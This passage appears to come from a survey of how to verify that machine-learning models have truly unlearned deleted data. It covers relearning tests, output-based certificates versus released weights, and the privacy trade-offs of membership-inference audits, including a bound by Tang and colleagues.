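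A relearning test can mislead if its fine-tuning teaches the model the forgotten facts being tested, as Zhili Feng and colleagues warned in 2025. The tester can reduce this risk by fine-tuning on some forgotten facts and asking only about unrelated others. It is better still to give a retrained model the same fine-tuning, because if the unlearned model then learns faster than the retrained one, that points to leftover information.

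Another approach is to examine the network directly. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) measure how much information a classifier's intermediate layers still contain about the labels it should have forgotten.

Comparing outputs can't replace such tests, because different weights can produce the same text. Two methods from 2026 deliberately keep the original model in place. Tiwary and colleagues let it draft every answer and use the unlearned model only as a filter. If the gap between the two models on a draft is too large, the software rejects the draft and requests another without the rejected words. Cong and colleagues adjust the original model's token scores with two small helper models, one trained to identify what to subtract and the other what to restore.

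A judge could fairly pass either system, since users see only the final answers. But anyone who obtained the original weights would have all the forgotten material. A certificate based on outputs may therefore be enough for an assistant the developer hosts, while a developer who releases weights for download also needs relearning tests.

### The privacy cost of an outside audit

People whose data a developer has deleted may want someone other than the developer to check that the model has unlearned it. A common method is a membership test, which tries to determine from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* reports that such a test can still detect unlearned texts with very high confidence. *SMI* (2026) cautions that membership tests carry an unavoidable error when auditors use them to check unlearning, because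 an unlearned example doesn't necessarily look like one the model never saw.

Tang and colleagues show that an audit can also expose people who never asked for deletion. They imagine a developer who may carry out only part of the unlearning, and an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about the retain set. The auditor may send queries and see the output probabilities, but not the weights. Let α be the chance of passing partial unlearning and α′ the chance of failing honest unlearning. Let β be the auditor's advantage over random guessing in telling whether a particular example is in the retain set. Then:

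β ≥ min(κ, 1) × (1 − α − α′) − error terms

The quantity κ is larger for a retained example that affects the model much as the forgotten ones do. The queries that reveal whether the developer removed the forgotten data then also reveal whether the similar example is still there. In simulations where the developer deleted at most a tenth of the data, κ was at least 0.2 for the most exposed examples. If both error rates are 5% and the error terms are negligible, β is at least 0.18, so the auditor could guess membership correctly 59% of the time instead of 50%.

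The theorem assumes that the model's loss is convex in its weights, as in logistic regression, so that training has a single best solution. It also assumes noisy responses and queries that the auditor chooses without knowing the retained example. As the training set grows, the error terms shrink, but deleting a fixed number of examples also has less effect, which makes the audit harder. Tang and colleagues therefore treat the bound as evidence that leakage exists, not as an estimate of its size. They observed the same trade-off in neural networks that classify shopping records and small images, but they didn't test language models.

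A developer who audits its own model already has the retain set, so the audit exposes nothing new. Adding noise to the model's responses hides retained data from an outside auditor, but it also hides incomplete unlearning, and the auditor can overcome the noise with more queries. Cryptographic proofs that the developer ran the unlearning procedure would reveal less, but dishonest developers can forge some of the existing ones. Tang and colleagues consider it an open problem to design an audit that catches dishonest developers, resists forgery and protects the retained data.
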